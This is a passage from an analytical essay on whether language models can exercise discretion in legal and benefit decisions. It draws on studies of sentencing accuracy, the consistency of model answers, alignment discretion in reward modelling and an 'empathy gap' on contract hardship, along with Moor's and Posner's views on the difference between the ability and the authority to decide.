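| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
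| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.6% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 89.8% | 7.8% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.4% | 11.7% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

To describe the direction of a model's mistakes, Tu and colleagues calculate

*polarity = (R − U) / (R + U)*,

where *R* is the number of cases closest to the rigid judgment and *U* the number closest to the unsupported one. A model whose mistakes are all rigid scores 1, and one whose mistakes are all unsupported scores −1. GPT-5.6 made 8 mistakes, 7 of them rigid, so its polarity is (7 − 1)/(7 + 1) = 0.75. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, have negative scores. The commercial models all lean towards rigidity, but they made so few mistakes that the lean is uncertain. Gemini's 12 mistakes divide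 7 to 5.

These results make it hard to argue that language models can only apply rules mechanically, but they don't show that GPT-5.6 judges well. The researchers treat the court's decision as correct, and they compare outcomes, such as the length of a sentence, without scoring the reasons. Moor would have wanted to examine the reasons when the standard is fuzzy. The models also received the candidate statutes and comparable precedents, so they didn't have to find the law. Since all the cases were concluded and public, some may have been in the models' training data, although the researchers changed the names and withheld the outcomes.

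Tu and colleagues also built a system around the small Qwen model. Separate agents established each element of the offence, and another then decided the case using "contextual skills", stored patterns that link circumstances to outcomes in earlier cases. The share of results closest to the court's rose from 54.7 to 85.2 per cent. Without the stored patterns, the mistakes shifted towards the statute's default outcome. The patterns seem to give the system some of what an official gains from experience, even though the underlying model did not change.

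Language models did much worse a year earlier in a test that checked their reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested them on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and a committee of experienced chamber members and judges assessed the answers. Factual correctness averaged 72 per cent, but the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40 per cent. One comment was that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When another language model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the committee's. Newer models may do better on such an exam, but a test that compares only outcomes can't show whether they do.

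### Agreement among machines

Models' answers also vary less than people's. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares human and model answers to 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers clustered tightly, while people's were spread out, often even when the typical answers were similar. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) likewise reports that people disagree much more than models when filling gaps in legal texts, and that the models converged across families, settings and prompts.

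Other researchers find models unstable. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes two earlier studies, by Waldon and colleagues and by Choi, in which a model's interpretation changed with the phrasing of the question. Those studies used only two and five scenarios, but the paper also ran wider tests and concludes that models' legal interpretations are unstable and don't match people's. Whether a model seems consistent probably depends on the task and on how much the tester rewords the question. An agency would need to test its own wording, because neither answer deserves much trust if "Was there good cause?" and "Does this excuse the delay?" produce different answers about the same letter.

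Rewording causes another problem for a judge who wants to know what ordinary people mean by a word. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using a model to replace the judge's subjective choices with evidence, as some people hope to do, instead draws attention to the discretionary decisions needed to infer ordinary meaning. In one American case, an appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Somebody still had to decide that the word's everyday meaning was what mattered.

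*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every model tested gave sentences closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately. But being close to the average makes a sentence more accurate only if the average is close to the right sentence. Suppose three judges would give a defendant 2, 4 and 9 years. Their average is 5 years, and their sentences differ from it by about 2.7 years on average. A model that gives 6 years differs from it by only 1. If the best sentence was 2 years, however, the model is wrong by 4 years and the judges by an average of 3.

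*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared how three models and three people graded legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with each other far more than the people did. On how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Yet each model's grades correlated only weakly with the human consensus. The paper concludes that the models share a pattern of their own. That may be right, but the people agreed so little that there was hardly a consensus for the models to match.

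The models' similarity matters most to a claimant when the models are wrong. An appeal against a human reviewer who is too hard on carers may reach someone who isn't, but if the agency's model has this tendency and the appeal goes to a model that shares it, the second decision will probably repeat the first.

### Principles that conflict

Developers also have to decide how a model should respond when good aims conflict. They often do this by showing human annotators two possible answers and asking which is better. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call the latitude this leaves "alignment discretion" and compare it with judicial discretion as Hart and Dworkin described it.

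In one example, someone tells a chatbot that he feels tired and can't concentrate. The answer should be accurate, refer him to experts and avoid making him anxious. An annotator who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that mentions depression, diabetes and even a brain tumour, while one who cares most about avoiding anxiety will prefer a gentler answer. Both are applying the same three principles, but the record contains only the answer each chose.

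Developers commonly use such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the probability of someone preferring answer *y₁* to answer *y₀*, for a given question *x*, is

*P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀))*,

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if *y₁* scores one point more, it is about 73 per cent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The annotators' priorities enter the model this way without anybody having written them down.

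Some developers write the principles down, as Anthropic did in a "constitution" for its Claude models. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that the model used one principle at a time during training. Applying the principles this way doesn't settle which should take priority when two conflict.

Buyl and colleagues measured how people and models set these priorities in two large collections of annotated answers about safety. They found that the annotators had wide discretion and frequently used it arbitrarily. Reward models trained on the annotations could closely reproduce the human priorities, but language models trained with those rewards did not reliably adopt them. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all differed significantly from the annotators' priorities.

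This is some evidence that models have priorities of their own, in the sense of regular patterns that nobody chose. It doesn't show that those priorities are worse than the annotators', since a model that departs from arbitrary judgments might be improving on them. But an agency that asks a model about good cause gets whatever balance between kindness and strictness the training happened to produce, and it can't find out what that balance is by reading its own guidance.

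### Hardship in a contract

*AI and the Law*, a summary of research at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, describes an experiment on how people and GPT-4o responded when the other party to a contract suffered genuine hardship. People sometimes gave up their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared the loss, and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. The summary calls this difference an "empathy gap".

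The experiment bears mainly on leniency, since a model could understand how serious the hardship was and still enforce the contract. The lenient answer is also not always better, because a benefit officer who gives up public money may be breaking the rules, whereas someone who gives up her own is being generous. The narrower worry with the late claim is that a model that regards strictness as the morally correct default may demand too much from a claimant before it accepts that his reason was good.

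The effect of Katz and Zamir's sympathy prompts suggests that developers can change such a default. More lenient output would not show that the model had begun to care. The experiments also leave open whether a claimant would feel that the machine had listened, because nobody in them talked to it.

### From written cases to an office

Whoever writes a test case has already chosen the facts, removed what seemed irrelevant and posed the question. An official usually starts with less. For example, a claimant may write only that he was looking after his dad, and the reviewer has to notice that this might be a valid excuse, find out how ill the father was and decide whether to believe the answer. A model may handle written cases perfectly without having been tested on the part of the job where an official would have made the difference.

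Tu and colleagues' study gives some support to this objection. When they replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions, the average score of their Qwen-based system fell by 24 points, more than twice the loss from removing any other component. The descriptions evidently left out useful information, though it's unclear whether this was tone of voice or facts the writer hadn't mentioned. The result also shows that software can use this information when it has the recordings.

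Posner adds that judges work inside an institution, where they belong to a hierarchy, deal with courts elsewhere and respond to political and social pressure. He doubts that anyone could easily reproduce this. Some of the pressure is hardly an advantage, as the bail judges who became stricter before elections showed. But working in an institution can also help. A reviewer who keeps seeing late claims from the same hospital may ask a colleague why, and learn that its social worker has left.

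The objection is much weaker where officials also work only from paper, as the bail judges mostly did. If a reviewer has two minutes and never telephones anyone, a written test closely resembles her job, and a model that does well on it may do the job as well as she does. An agency could find out more by having a model draft decisions on incoming claims for six months without acting on the drafts. Officials would decide the same claims separately, and experienced colleagues could then compare the two sets of reasons without knowing which set the model wrote.

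### Ability without power

Even if the model did better in this comparison, it would still have no authority to accept a claim. Moor separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may have the ability to make an American president's decisions, but only one has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. People can delegate power to a computer in the same way, but the computer doesn't acquire it by being good at the task.

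These experiments study discretion almost entirely as conduct. Researchers record how often a model follows precedent or how much its answers vary, and infer something about the faculty behind that conduct. The inference is stronger when the decider responds to relevant changes in a case and gives reasons that hold up when checked. The prompt and the agency's guidance determine how much room the model has to choose. None of the scores in these studies is evidence of whether a model has the authority to decide.

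Some writers define discretion in a way that lets machines exercise it. Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Jesse Lecy introduced the term "artificial discretion" for software that performs tasks requiring non-trivial decisions. By this definition, a model that assesses good cause exercises discretion, but a program that subtracts two dates does not. The term is useful for describing how work moves from officials to software, but it conveys little about how well the software judges and nothing about whether anyone has allowed it to decide.

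*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a related point about language models that interpret statutes and contracts. It argues that producing text isn't enough for a legitimate act of legal interpretation, whether a human or a computer does it, and that supporters of the practice haven't explained what else is needed. In private disputes, the parties' agreement might supply part of it. Posner thinks AI could become established in arbitration before it does in courts, and he mentions that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform. A benefit claimant, however, has not agreed to have a machine decide the claim.

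Posner would keep people making decisions even when both answers are defensible. In his lecture he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This preference can't rest on skill, since people are no better than machines at flipping coins. He wants somebody to argue with, which has more to do with moral standing than with good judgement.

Moor instead argued that the only thing computers should never decide is what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. For other decisions, people should choose between human and computer by asking which serves those goals and values better. He rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions people want to make, since a computer might save many more lives. He also rejected a general right to override computers. If they drove cars far more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever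 someone took the wheel, there would be a good moral argument for not letting people drive. Computers can't be held legally or morally responsible, so people must also keep asking how good the software is and why they are using it.

Moor thought this ban would exclude very little, because people rarely change their basic goals. But he counted priorities as goals, and people set priorities all the time in ordinary decisions. Whoever decides that caring for a dying parent excuses five days but not fifteen has set a priority between helping people and keeping the scheme orderly, and after a few thousand such decisions that priority is the agency's policy. A model that made those decisions alone would do much of what Moor wanted to forbid. The agency could avoid this by having officials settle a set of difficult claims first, publish their reasons and give these to the model as guidance. It would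 then need to send unfamiliar cases back to those officials, including any that the model did not flag as unfamiliar.
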